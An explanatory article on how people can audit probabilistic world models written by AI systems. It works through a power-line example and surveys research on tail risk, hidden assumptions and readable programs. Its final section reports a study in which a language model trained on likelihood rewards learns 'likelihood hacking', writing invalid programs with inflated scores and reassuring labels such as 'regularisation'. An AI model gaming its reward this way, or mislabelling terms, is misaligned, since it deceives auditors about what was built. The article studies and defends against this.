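# Human auditability of AI-built probabilistic world models

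## What is an AI-built probabilistic world model, and what does auditing one involve?

A probabilistic world model is a mathematical description of how some part of the world behaves, and it gives probabilities for what may happen. It might describe the yearly load on one power line or a whole epidemic. Scientists and engineers have long written such models by hand. Large language models now write them too, usually as short computer programs, and also test and revise them, which used to take up much of a statistician's time. An AI system that does this work is the model's builder. The person who has to decide whether to trust the model did not write it, so they need a way to check it.

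### A model in five lines

Suppose a grid company has recorded the highest load on a certain power line in each of the past 30 years, in megawatts (MW), and wants to know what peaks to expect. A simple model treats the peaks as scattered around some typical value. The company knows neither the typical value nor the size of the scatter. In a simplified notation, close to that of real languages such as Stan and PyMC, the model looks like this:

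```
mean   ~ Normal(100, 20)
spread ~ HalfNormal(15)
for year in 1 to 30:
    peak[year] ~ Normal(mean, spread)
observe(peak = readings)
```

The sign `~` stands for a random draw: the quantity on its left comes from the distribution on its right.

The line `mean ~ Normal(100, 20)` is the model's prior for the typical peak, meaning the probability distribution it gives to that unknown quantity before using the data. "Normal" is the bell curve, here centred on 100 MW with a standard deviation (the usual measure of width) of 20 MW, so the model gives about 95% probability to a typical peak between roughly 60 and 140 MW. The line `spread ~ HalfNormal(15)` is the prior for the scatter. Because a spread cannot be negative, it uses only the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, which puts about 95% of the probability below 30 MW.

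The loop describes how the readings arise by drawing a peak for each of the 30 years from a bell curve with the mean and spread already chosen. These two lines contain assumptions that are easy to miss. Every year has the same mean, so the model cannot represent growing demand. Each year's draw is also independent, so once the mean and spread are fixed, a high peak last year does not make a high peak this year more likely. The last line, `observe`, links the simulated peaks to the company's real readings.

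Without that last line, the program is a simulator. One run might draw a mean of 93 and a spread of 8, then produce 30 peaks, most of them between 77 and 109 MW. The next run would produce different peaks. A model that describes how to generate data in this way is called a generative model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly describes probabilistic programming languages as a way to write executable models of how observations arise from latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the mean and spread here. A probabilistic program defines a probability model by drawing random quantities and stating how the observed data depend on them.

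With the last line in place, the computer reasons backwards from the readings to the unknowns. It needs the likelihood, the part of the model that gives the probability of the observed data for any given values of the unknowns. In this program the likelihood is the height of the bell curve at each reading, multiplied over all 30 years. Bayes' rule then combines it with the priors:

posterior(mean, spread) ∝ prior(mean) × prior(spread) × likelihood(readings, given mean and spread)

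The posterior is the distribution of the unknowns after taking the data into account. If the spread is fixed at 10 MW to simplify the arithmetic, and the 30 readings average 104 MW, the prior for the mean has a weight of 1/20² = 0.0025 and the readings together have a weight of 30/10² = 0.3. The posterior for the mean is then a bell curve centred on (0.0025 × 100 + 0.3 × 104) / 0.3025, or about 103.97 MW, with a standard deviation of 1/√0.3025, or about 1.8 MW. The prior has little effect because the data have 120 times its weight. Next year's peak is much less certain than the mean, with a standard deviation of about 10.2 MW, nearly all of which comes from the scatter between years.

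Most models have no such formula, so probabilistic programming languages use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that generate thousands of values of the unknowns in proportion to their posterior probability. Because the language handles the sampling, the writer only has to specify the model, and its text can be short enough for a person to read.

### How a language model builds one

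Statisticians usually propose a model, fit it, check how its simulated data differ from the real data, and revise it. This cycle is called Box's loop, after the statistician George Box. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) automated it in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*. One language model receives the data and a description of them and writes several candidate programs in PyMC. Standard software fits each program and scores it by how well it predicts observations left out of the fit. A second language model, the critic, receives the best programs with their scores and summaries of their simulated data, and writes comments on what to try next. The comments and the top programs go into the prompt for the next round. In the power line example, the first round might produce the five-line program, the critic might comment that recent peaks are above the model's average, and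 the second round might add a trend.

Li and colleagues ran this loop for three rounds of eight programs on four real datasets, and again on simulated versions of them, with and without descriptive labels. The resulting programs matched those of human experts in 9 of the 12 cases. In one of the misses, the system was given a labelled count of peregrine falcons and chose a textbook population growth curve that could not reproduce the population's early decline. On simulated counts, it did better without labels, when it chose a plain polynomial, than with them. A builder's background knowledge can therefore lead it to choose a standard model that does not suit the data.

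AI model builders in 2026 need less supporting software than earlier ones did. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) gave a general coding agent a 56-line file of instructions and a short description of each dataset. The agent edited a Stan program, ran it, and kept or undid each change according to its score on data hidden from the agent. The main test used 500 observations, about 6% of them extreme outliers. The agent began with a straight line and a normal distribution. Its first revision replaced the line with a curve and the normal distribution with a Student-t, a bell curve with heavier tails that a few extreme values distort less. This revision cut the error score from 2.16 to 1.32. After ten more revisions the score was 1.23, compared with a floor of 1.14 for the true process.

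Other builders collect their own data. In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a language model proposes new candidate models when the existing ones fit badly, Bayesian inference weighs the candidates, and the system next runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most. Murphy tested the system on simulated diabetic patients, each represented by 13 hidden variables. For each patient, it started from two six-hour episodes and chose four more combinations of meal and insulin dose. It then predicted glucose under twelve new combinations with lower error than the alternatives Murphy tried. Murphy calls the resulting models mechanistic world models, meaning that they consist of separate, scientifically meaningful parts, and uses them to predict the effects of interventions. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar goal in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model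 Discovery*. In their framework, a language model refines a population of candidate simulators, and a likelihood-based score determines the weight of each one.

Language models can also write the sampling code itself from a plain-language description. In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) built a system that did this for 136 benchmark models, and every sampler passed the system's automatic checks within five attempts. When they switched the checks off during generation, only 28 of 80 samplers passed them afterwards. Much of the reliability therefore comes from the checking, and the researchers warn that code that passes can still contain silent errors.

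The most demanding use for such models is guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines this as a family of approaches in which a verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on probability, that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The guarantee covers only the world as the model describes it, so if the model is flawed, a proof can be valid even though the system is dangerous. People therefore need good reason to trust the model before they rely on the proof.

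### What an audit is

In an audit, someone other than the builder judges whether people can rely on a model for a stated use. A model is auditable to the degree that an auditor can reach a justified judgement from the program and its records, with the time and skill available. Auditability therefore depends on the auditor as well as the code. A statistician can easily audit a five-line program, but the manager who has to sign off on the new power line may not be able to audit it at all.

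The stated use matters because the same program can pass for one purpose and fail for another. The power-line model may be good enough for a planner who wants a typical peak for next year's budget. An engineer who needs the chance that the load exceeds the line's rating should hold the model to a higher standard, because that chance depends on rare extremes. Zou and colleagues similarly recommend their own system for rapid exploration, but want further checks on its samplers before anyone uses them to confirm a finding.

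Other activities resemble auditing and can contribute to it. Reproducing a result means running the same code on the same readings and getting 103.97 MW again, which also reproduces any mistake in the code. Explaining a single output means tracing a forecast, such as 112 MW, back to the values of the mean and spread that produced it. That explanation can be correct even if the assumption of constant demand is wrong.

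Testing predictions comes closer to an audit, since a model that predicts badly has something wrong with it. But a model can also predict well and still be wrong. In one of Murphy's chemistry tasks, the system settled on the true reaction law multiplied by three extra fitted factors that do not belong there, and this model still met the benchmark's accuracy standard. Murphy scores predictions rather than the recovery of a unique mechanism because different hidden mechanisms can predict much the same outcomes.

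Some researchers use "audit" more loosely. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator audits clinical prediction networks by sending them queries, without opening the model file. It chooses a reference, searches for departures from it, measures them and reports them in plain language. This approach is practical because a vendor doesn't have to disclose anything. But the language model reported the networks' noise and training artefacts as faithfully as the structure that the researchers had planted. Queries can show how a model behaves, but not why it behaves that way or whether anyone had a good reason to build it so.

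### Four things to inspect

An auditor of an AI-built model can ask for the program, the modelling decisions, the sources of the priors and the revision history. As the power-line example shows, each of these can reveal a mistake that the others would not.

The builder's code might contain `Normal(mean, spread**2)`, which passes a variance where the language expects a standard deviation. *REFINESTAT* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) gives this error as an example of PyMC code from small language models that can run but encodes the wrong model, and notes that it often inflates uncertainty. In the power-line model, the error would be harder to spot. The spread is free to vary, so fitting would settle on about 3.2. The code would then use its square, 10, as the standard deviation, and the predictions would hardly change. The builder's summary would still describe a normal distribution with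 unknown mean and spread. But an engineer who took the reported 3.2 MW for the standard deviation would underestimate the yearly variation by a factor of three, and could find the cause only in the code.

A modelling decision is a choice between defensible alternatives that shapes the model, such as a distribution, a variable left out or a rule for missing data. Building a model involves many such choices, and *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) defines the whole workflow as a collection of iterative steps and sequential decisions. Suppose the builder justified the bell curve by saying that each reading is an average over many hours and that averages tend towards a normal distribution. Averages do tend that way, but the readings are yearly maxima, so the argument does not apply. A builder who understood the data and accepted the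 bell curve as a rough first attempt would have written the same five lines, so the misunderstanding appears only in the recorded reason. A silent decision is a choice that the builder makes in code but never mentions in the written account. The constant mean in the five-line program would be one if the builder never discussed growth in demand. Some systems now record decisions and reasons automatically. The agents described in *Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow* (Sun, Gordon and Ge, 2026) produce traces meant to document every modelling decision, though such a trace is still the builder's own account.

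An auditor can't tell from the program alone where the numbers in its priors came from. Suppose the program had `Normal(104, 1.8)` as the prior for the mean. Those figures might come from an earlier study of a similar line and add real information, or they might come from the 30 readings themselves, in which case the model counts the same data twice. In the second case, with the spread again fixed at 10 MW, the posterior standard deviation of the mean would fall from about 1.8 to 1.3 MW without any new information.

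Builders do sometimes base priors on the data being modelled. In a model of sea cow growth, Li and colleagues' system capped the animals' eventual length at 3 and added the comment "bounded by observed data". Without that comment, a reader could assume the cap came from zoological knowledge. Dürr reports similar behaviour and concedes that it blurs prior and likelihood. He finds it acceptable when the goal is prediction, because the result is still tested on held-out data, but advises analysts who want genuine inference to set their own priors before the final run. To follow that advice, an auditor first needs to find out which priors came from the data.

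The revision history records every version in order, including abandoned ones, with its test results and the reason for each change. Suppose the builder set aside the last five of 30 annual readings for testing, tried twelve versions against them, refitted the best one to all 30 readings and reported its test score as if it were the only version tried. With only five test readings, one of the twelve versions may well score highly by luck. The reported score could therefore overstate the model's accuracy even if the final program, the reasons for its assumptions and the sources of its priors were all sound.

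Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, expect analysts to fit many models to any problem and rely on only some of them, so abandoned versions are not a sign of misconduct. An auditor still needs to know how many there were. On one of Dürr's datasets, the agent's fifth version scored 1.4014, slightly better than the 1.4039 of the process that had generated the data. Dürr attributes this to mild overfitting from repeated scoring against one test set. He could make that comparison because he had generated the data himself. The grid company doesn't know the process that generated its data, so its auditor would have to judge the score by the number of attempts behind it.

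## Why is a good fit to the data not enough?

An auditor could trust the power-line model's test score and still not know whether the line is safe. Suppose the line can carry 154 MW, and the company requires the chance of a higher peak in any year to stay below 1 in 10,000. The model's estimate of that chance depends on the shape of its distribution at loads far above the usual peaks, and 30 readings contain very little information about that shape.

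### Two models that fit alike

Take the mean as 104 MW and the standard deviation as 10 MW, so that 154 MW lies five standard deviations above the mean. One candidate is the normal distribution of the five-line program. The other is a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a setting that controls how heavy the tails are (lower means heavier). Its variance is 4/(4 − 2) = 2, so dividing its draws by √2 gives it the same variance as a standard normal distribution. A reading k standard deviations above the mean then corresponds to t = k√2 on the original Student-t, whose upper tail has an exact formula:

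P(T > t) = 1/2 − (3/4)s + (1/4)s³, where s = t/√(t² + 4)

At three standard deviations, t² = 18 and s = √(18/22) ≈ 0.9045, so the chance is about 0.0066 a year. At five, t² = 50 and s = √(50/54) ≈ 0.9623, so the chance is about 0.00106 a year. The figures for the normal distribution come from standard tables.

| | Normal | Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a peak above 134 MW (three standard deviations) | 0.00135 | 0.0066 |
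| Expected number of such peaks in 30 years | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Yearly chance of a peak above 154 MW (five standard deviations) | 0.0000003 | 0.00106 |
| Result against the limit of 0.0001 | passes | fails |

A 30-year record without any peak above 134 MW has a probability of 96% under the normal model and 82% under the Student-t, so it barely favours either. The readings nearer the centre help a little more. If the normal model is true and the company somehow knows the mean and spread exactly, 30 readings typically favour it by a factor of about 3.6. Reaching a factor of 100 would take more than a century of readings. Yet the chance of an overload is about 3 in 10 million under the normal model and about 1 in 1,000 under the Student-t, a difference of a factor of about 3,700.

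Averaging the two models doesn't avoid the problem. The combined chance stays below the limit only if the Student-t gets less than about 9% of the weight. If the company starts with equal weights, evidence of 3.6 to 1 against the Student-t still leaves it with 22%. So someone has to judge the tail on other grounds, such as whether a fault on a neighbouring line could divert its load onto this one. Seeing `Normal` in the program gives an auditor a reason to ask this, which the score alone does not.

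An AI builder that works from a score has the same difficulty. Extreme outliers in the data led Dürr's agent to the Student-t, but 30 ordinary yearly peaks would give it no such signal. A wrong change can also improve the score. In another simulated dataset, the true process gave each of 15 groups its own straight line. The agent added a bend to the lines, and its score on held-out data improved.

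### Where testing runs out

A better score would not solve the problem of rare events. Forecasters usually grade probability forecasts with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, showed that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish between different tail behaviours. For example, if the power-line model drew 99% of its peaks from the normal distribution and 1% from the Student-t, its expected score would hardly change, but its chance of an overload would rise about 38-fold. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can require large samples even where a suitable score exists.

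Data can also be insufficient because nobody has yet taken the action whose effect the model should predict. Suppose the highest loads have always come on hot working days, when air conditioners and factories both run at full power. One model attributes the peaks mainly to the air conditioners, another mainly to the factories, and both fit every reading. The company wants to know how far the peak would fall if it paid the factories to close on hot days. The models predict different reductions, and more years of ordinary operation won't show which prediction is better as long as the two loads rise together.

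*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for causal models with yes-or-no variables. For any method that learns only from observation, the worst-case error rate on interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data perfectly. More data of the same kind cannot remove the part of this error caused by situations that never occur in the data.

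They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. The researchers then edited single digits, which could produce combinations absent from the training data. On the edited pictures, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which colour-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones.

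Tests can settle such questions if they include interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure keeps a set of candidate explanations, tries an intervention for which they predict different results, and discards those that were wrong. It needed 13.6 interventions per image on average to certify how a network read the digits. But the certificate holds only if the true explanation is among the candidates, so someone still has to judge whether the set is complete. When a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, certificates about that component could be invalid with no sign of a problem. A check with twenty random interventions refuted 69% of those certificates.

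Measurement can impose a similar limit. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, argues that if scientists observe a system only through a proxy, even infinite data can be consistent with several incompatible mechanisms.

Finally, conditions may change once a model is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. They take this as evidence that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, but only under the same conditions. If human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. This is one reason to leave human behaviour open in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations.

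The vulnerable assumption in the power-line program is that the mean stays constant. If a new data centre raised the typical peak from 104 to 124 MW, the line's limit would be three standard deviations above the mean instead of five. The chance of an overload under the normal model would rise from about 3 in 10 million to 1 in 740. No test on the past 30 years of data could have revealed this risk, but an auditor can see the assumption in the program's loop.

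### Can a track record replace inspection?

People rely on many computations that nobody has checked step by step. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that justify its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know them all. Even the five-line program leads to an opaque computation in this sense, because a person can read the five lines but can't follow every operation the computer performs to sample the posterior. An auditor who accepts those samples is trusting the software, so inspecting a model never removes the need for that trust.

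Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, turn this observation into a general defence called computational reliabilism. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They do not have to survey its steps. A history of successful use is one source of reliability, alongside expert knowledge and two kinds of checking:

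- Verification and validation test whether the code solves the intended equations and whether its results match the world. Calibration tests for model programs, which use data simulated from the model itself, can catch faulty code but take the model's assumptions as given.
- Robustness analysis compares models built in different ways. In Durán and Formanek's example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, while one of them put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher. The agreement supports the timing more than the size.

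Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for trusting these sources, which ordinary reliabilism does not require.

A robustness analysis that replaced the normal distribution with a Student-t could expose the power-line model's weakness, but an analyst is much more likely to try that replacement after reading the program.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning but denies that accuracy is enough. One example is a neural network that classified people in about 1,850 ID photos as criminal or non-criminal, with a reported accuracy of around 95%. Durán argues that its developers still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal concept and the network used only facial features. Durán, a leading defender of reliabilism, therefore also wants to know how a model's concepts relate to established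 knowledge, which an auditor cannot learn from the accuracy score.

A track record supports a particular use only if it contains enough outcomes of the relevant kind and the new use resembles the old ones. Durán and Formanek claim only that a process reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one, and they warn against moving a successful method to a completely different domain. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for cancer diagnosis and treatment. It had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' best diagnoses.

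It is hard to collect enough outcomes for a rare overload. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 years without an overload, since 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05. A thousand lines could provide that many years of data in 30 years if they were alike and their peaks were independent, but the peaks are not independent because one heatwave can raise the load on all the lines at once.

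Weather forecasters come closer, because they can check forecasts at thousands of places every day. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI systems with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Over land in 2022, 39–45% of record-breaking temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the AI systems. Statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to a similar level, but the AI systems still had better overall scores on extremes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that AI ensembles kept their lead well beyond past heat and cold records, but their advantage for wind shrank at more extreme speeds.

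These results suggest that a model based on physical equations is not necessarily safer beyond the range of past data. They also show that track records need careful interpretation. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found AI models worse than physics-based models at forecasting record-breaking events. Both newer papers object that it tested AI models trained to predict an average outcome, which smooths away extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking of such single-outcome forecasts.

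An untried intervention has no track record. The grid company could begin to build one by paying the factories to close on a few hot days. Changed conditions are harder to deal with, because the present can stop resembling the past before anyone notices. Durán accepts that repeated failures would make an algorithm unreliable, but the company wants to know whether its model is unreliable before the first overload. Anyone judging whether new conditions resemble the old ones in the ways that matter needs to know which quantities the model holds constant.

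### What a readable model can cost

Choosing a readable model can mean accepting worse predictions. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compared readable methods with TabICLv2, an opaque network pretrained to make predictions from tables. They used four collections of classification tasks, with at most 1,600 training rows per task. Explainable boosting machines, which add up visible contributions from the inputs, were on average 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, depending on the collection. Logistic regression, a simpler method, was 5.9 to 10.8 points less accurate. On 119 datasets with numerical outcomes, the typical error was 0.48 of the outcome's standard deviation for TabICLv2, 0.60 for explainable boosting machines and 0.70 for a plain linear model.

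Eisenberg and colleagues' own method cuts the classification gap to 1.1 points by fitting a readable linear rule for each prediction. But it uses the opaque network to choose similar past cases and to supply the values the rule is fitted to. They acknowledge that the rule's coefficients don't show how an input affected those earlier steps. An auditor could therefore read the whole rule without learning why the system arrived at it.

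The loss in accuracy may be smaller for a program written for one problem. On Dürr's regression data with outliers, the agent's Stan program matched TabPFN, another pretrained network, when given 68 training observations, and did slightly better with 500 (an error score of 1.23 against 1.25). But this was a single simulated problem, and the agent could use its test score to guide each revision.

A simpler readable model does not necessarily predict worse than a more complex one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. For numerical outcomes, they found no significant difference between explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula. They also cite earlier work as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. But they did not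 test opaque models, and Eisenberg and colleagues' results suggest that an accuracy gap remains between readable models and the latest pretrained networks.

For models of whole environments, results depend heavily on the task. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that in two symbolic domains, verified code predicted every outcome exactly, while the learned models' exact accuracy fell to zero far outside their training range. Such domains favour code because a programmer can state their rules exactly. In a Minecraft crafting task, *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) found that symbolic rules scored 81.2% against a neural model's 75.4% with one underlying language model, but 77.0% against 85.1% with another.

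The grid company could reasonably accept an opaque model for next year's budget if the model predicts typical peaks better, since the company can check it against a new reading every year. For the 154 MW limit, a few points of accuracy on ordinary peaks would not make up for a hidden assumption about the tail, which can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

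## Can a person tell from the program what the model assumes?

The statements in the power-line program show a reader which quantities the model contains, what each one depends on and which distribution it has. Taka, Stein and Williamson (2022), in *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?*, call statements of this kind the most informative way to communicate a probabilistic model. A diagram of the same model would show the dependencies, but usually not their formulas.

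However, the program's text doesn't show which variables are missing. A reader would notice that temperature is absent, for example, only if they thought of it themselves. Other assumptions are hard to find because they aren't contained in any single line.

### What the lines imply together

Taka and colleagues give an example with three lines, shown here in the notation of the power-line program:

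```
nu ~ Exponential(0.1)
b  ~ Normal(100, 10)
a  ~ StudentT(nu, 0, exp(-2 * b))
```

They suggest that a layperson might struggle to work out how the uncertainty about `a` changes as `b` grows. The width of the Student-t distribution is e^b, which is one divided by the square root of the last argument, so each increase of 1 in `b` makes `a` about 2.7 times as uncertain. At `b` = 100, the typical value in this model, the width is about 3 × 10^43, although none of the three lines looks strange by itself.

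In the power-line program, `Normal` describes a year's peak for a known mean and spread, but the company knows neither. Its forecast has to average over all the plausible values, including spreads well above 10 MW, which contribute most of the risk of an overload. If the 30 readings average 104 MW with a standard deviation of 10 MW, the fitted program gives a chance of about 2 in 100,000 that next year's peak exceeds 154 MW. That is still below the company's limit of 1 in 10,000, but it is some 60 times the chance if the mean and spread were fixed at 104 and 10 MW, which is 3 in 10 million. A reader who saw `Normal` and looked up five standard deviations in a table would wrongly get the smaller figure.

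Auditors can discover such consequences by running the program. Without its `observe` line, the power-line model produces peaks with a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25 MW, and about 1.7% of them exceed 154 MW. It is much easier for an engineer to judge whether this prediction, made without any data, is sensible than to judge the numbers 20 and 15.

### Clear code that computes badly

A person can also tell little from a model's text about whether the computer can fit it. In *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging*, Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito (2025) give the example of a well-known model of how coaching at eight schools affected scores on the SAT, an American school test. Each school has its own coaching effect, drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. The PyMC program follows the mathematics almost line by line, but it does not approximate the posterior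 well.

The scale of the school effects depends on another unknown, the spread between schools. The eight effects must lie close together when that spread is small, but they can range widely when it is large, and the sampler has trouble moving through both regions. The fix is to draw eight standardised values from a fixed normal distribution, multiply them by the spread and add the mean. The new program defines the same model, but a person would probably find it harder to read.

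An auditor can't notice this problem without the sampler's diagnostics. The main ones compare several independent runs and count the steps at which the sampler went wrong. Even this small model has ten unknowns, so four runs produce 40 plots of each type.

The readable model is further removed from the computation when the builder also writes the sampler. Zou and colleagues' system shows the user the model's formulas, a graph of its dependencies and a summary table, and writes code only after the user confirms them. In one demonstration, the user approved seven formulas and the system then wrote a 33-kilobyte C++ file. An automatic check found that the dependency graph for predictions in the file's first version did not match the approved description. A user who approves the formulas therefore still needs evidence that the code implements them.

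Researchers have rarely measured how well people understand probabilistic programs. In a discussion paper on the usability of these languages, Mansinghka, Paige and colleagues (2019) wrote that basic questions in the psychology of programming had received very little attention. The few experiments are small and mostly compare tools:

- *A Live, Multiple-Representation Probabilistic Programming Environment For Novices* (2016) reports that 16 participants described and debugged programs more efficiently with several linked views of a program than with a text editor alone.
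- Taka and colleagues showed 26 people plots of values simulated from a model. Half of them could select a range of one variable and watch the others change. This helped most with unfamiliar or layered models, and it also made people more confident.
- Nussbaumer and colleagues gave 18 experienced participants a debugger that displays diagnostics and warnings while the sampler runs. It reduced the time and difficulty of finding and fixing problems.

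These results support giving auditors more than the source code, but they don't show how often a person who reads only the code would identify what the model assumes.

### Programs that define no probability model

A program can be readable, run without errors and still fail to define a probability model. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model quickly starts writing such programs when its training rewards high likelihood.

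The reward in their experiment was the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, averaged over its priors. This is normally a reasonable way to compare models because the probabilities of all possible datasets add up to 1, so a model can give more probability to the observed data only by giving less to other datasets. If a program can violate that constraint, the reward is no longer a valid comparison.

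For each prompt, the researchers simulated three flips of a coin with a random bias. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote PyMC programs to explain the three results, and standard software ran each program to compute its score. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring kinds of program more likely. The researchers requested 800 programs per training step, 160 for each of five prompts. The instructions permitted `pm.Potential`, a command that adds any amount the programmer chooses to the model's log-probability. Statisticians use it legitimately, for example to write a custom prior.

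Three flips have only eight possible outcomes, which makes the total easy to check. An honest program looks like this:

```
p ~ Beta(1, 1)
for i in 1 to 3:
    flip[i] ~ Bernoulli(p)
observe(flip = data)
```

`Beta(1, 1)` treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and `Bernoulli(p)` is a single flip that lands heads with probability p. Averaging over the bias gives a probability of 1/4 for three heads, 1/4 for three tails and 1/12 for each of the six mixed sequences. The total is 1/4 + 1/4 + 6/12 = 1.

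Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking by this total. If Z(y) is the marginal likelihood that a program reports for a dataset y, the program hacks the likelihood when

Σ Z(y) ≠ 1, summed over every possible dataset y,

for at least one setting of its inputs. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Because the software only estimates Z, the researchers flagged a program when the logarithm of its total differed from zero by more than 0.05.

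One program from the training added a constant of about 9.21 to its log-likelihood, which multiplies the reported probability of each of the eight outcomes by 10,000 without improving any prediction. Other faulty programs observe the same data twice, which squares the likelihood, or add two densities instead of mixing them with weights that sum to 1, which doubles the total probability. Another generated program computed the coin's bias from the flips and then used that bias to predict the same flips.

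The table shows the results of the two main training runs. A program that computes its score correctly can't score above zero here, because the score is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Valid programs that use `pm.Potential` | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a score above zero | 64 | 42 |
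| Programs at the maximum allowed score of +20 | 5 | 12 |
| Highest share of faulty programs in one periodic check | 12.5% | 20.0% |

Some high-scoring faulty programs appeared in the first few steps. The researchers also computed the full total for a small sample of programs every five steps, and at step 5 one of eight programs was faulty in each run. A score of +20 corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million.

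These faults appeared early but did not become common. Programs with impossible scores made up about 0.3% of the valid ones, and the periodic checks covered only five to ten programs each, so the 20% represents one or two programs. For comparison, a rough classifier flagged 0.8% of 1,400 programs from seven language models without this training. In a separate experiment on regression in Stan, one program added its own squared errors to its score, so a worse fit received a higher reward. It scored about 1,842, against an average of −2.9. The model's output still narrowed to a small set of ordinary programs during training, rather than to programs like this one.

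### Misleading names and comments

Some of the added terms had reassuring labels such as "regularisation" or "smoothness". Regularisation is a standard technique that pulls estimates towards moderate values to avoid overfitting. One generated program contained this line, shortened slightly here:

```
Potential('regularisation', -10 * log(abs(p - 0.5) + 1e-6))
```

The term favours a coin bias near 0.5, as a genuine regulariser might. But a proper prior that favours 0.5 must take probability from other values. This term instead adds at least 6.9 to the log-score for every possible bias, because p is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5, and so it multiplies the reported likelihood of every dataset by at least 1,000. A reader can't discover this from the label, but can by trying p = 0 and p = 1.

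Another program used the label "bias_prior" for a term that was not a prior. In a regression experiment, the language model added log(sigma) − 1 to the score and described it in a comment as an optional prior on the residual variance to improve identifiability (whether the data can determine a quantity). The program already had a prior for sigma, a half-Cauchy distribution, which has a very heavy tail. The log(sigma) term multiplies this distribution by sigma, which gives a curve with infinite area, so the combination is not a probability distribution.

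The experiment did not test whether the language model chose these labels to deceive anyone, and it may just have attached familiar names to a familiar command. Either way, an auditor has to work out what the expression does and check whether its name is accurate. As a precaution, the auditor could first read the program with its comments removed and its labels replaced by neutral ones.

Even the expression can mislead someone who tests it at a few typical values. In two of the patterns Karwowski and colleagues catalogued, the added term was roughly zero at any single posterior draw, and the inflation appeared only when the software averaged over all the unknowns.

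### A language that rules out the fault

Karwowski and colleagues' remedy is to restrict what the builder can write. They define a small language with three rules:

1. The program uses each data point exactly once, in an `observe` statement. After that, the value can appear elsewhere like any ordinary number.
2. The program can't add free terms to its score.
3. The program can't add densities together. It can still mix them with weights that sum to 1.

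These rules are enough to make the total equal 1. Suppose there are two readings, y₁ and y₂. Rule 1 means each reading contributes one factor to the score, and rule 2 means nothing else does. The reported likelihood is therefore q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁), where the second factor is the probability of the second reading given the first. Rule 3 ensures each factor comes from a proper distribution, so summing over y₂ first gives 1 for every value of y₁. That leaves the sum of q(y₁), which is also 1. The same argument works for any number of readings. Averaging over the model's unknowns doesn't change the total, because they come from proper distributions too.

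Karwowski and colleagues show that a safe program's expected score on new data equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. The builder can therefore raise that score only by bringing the model's distribution closer to the true one.

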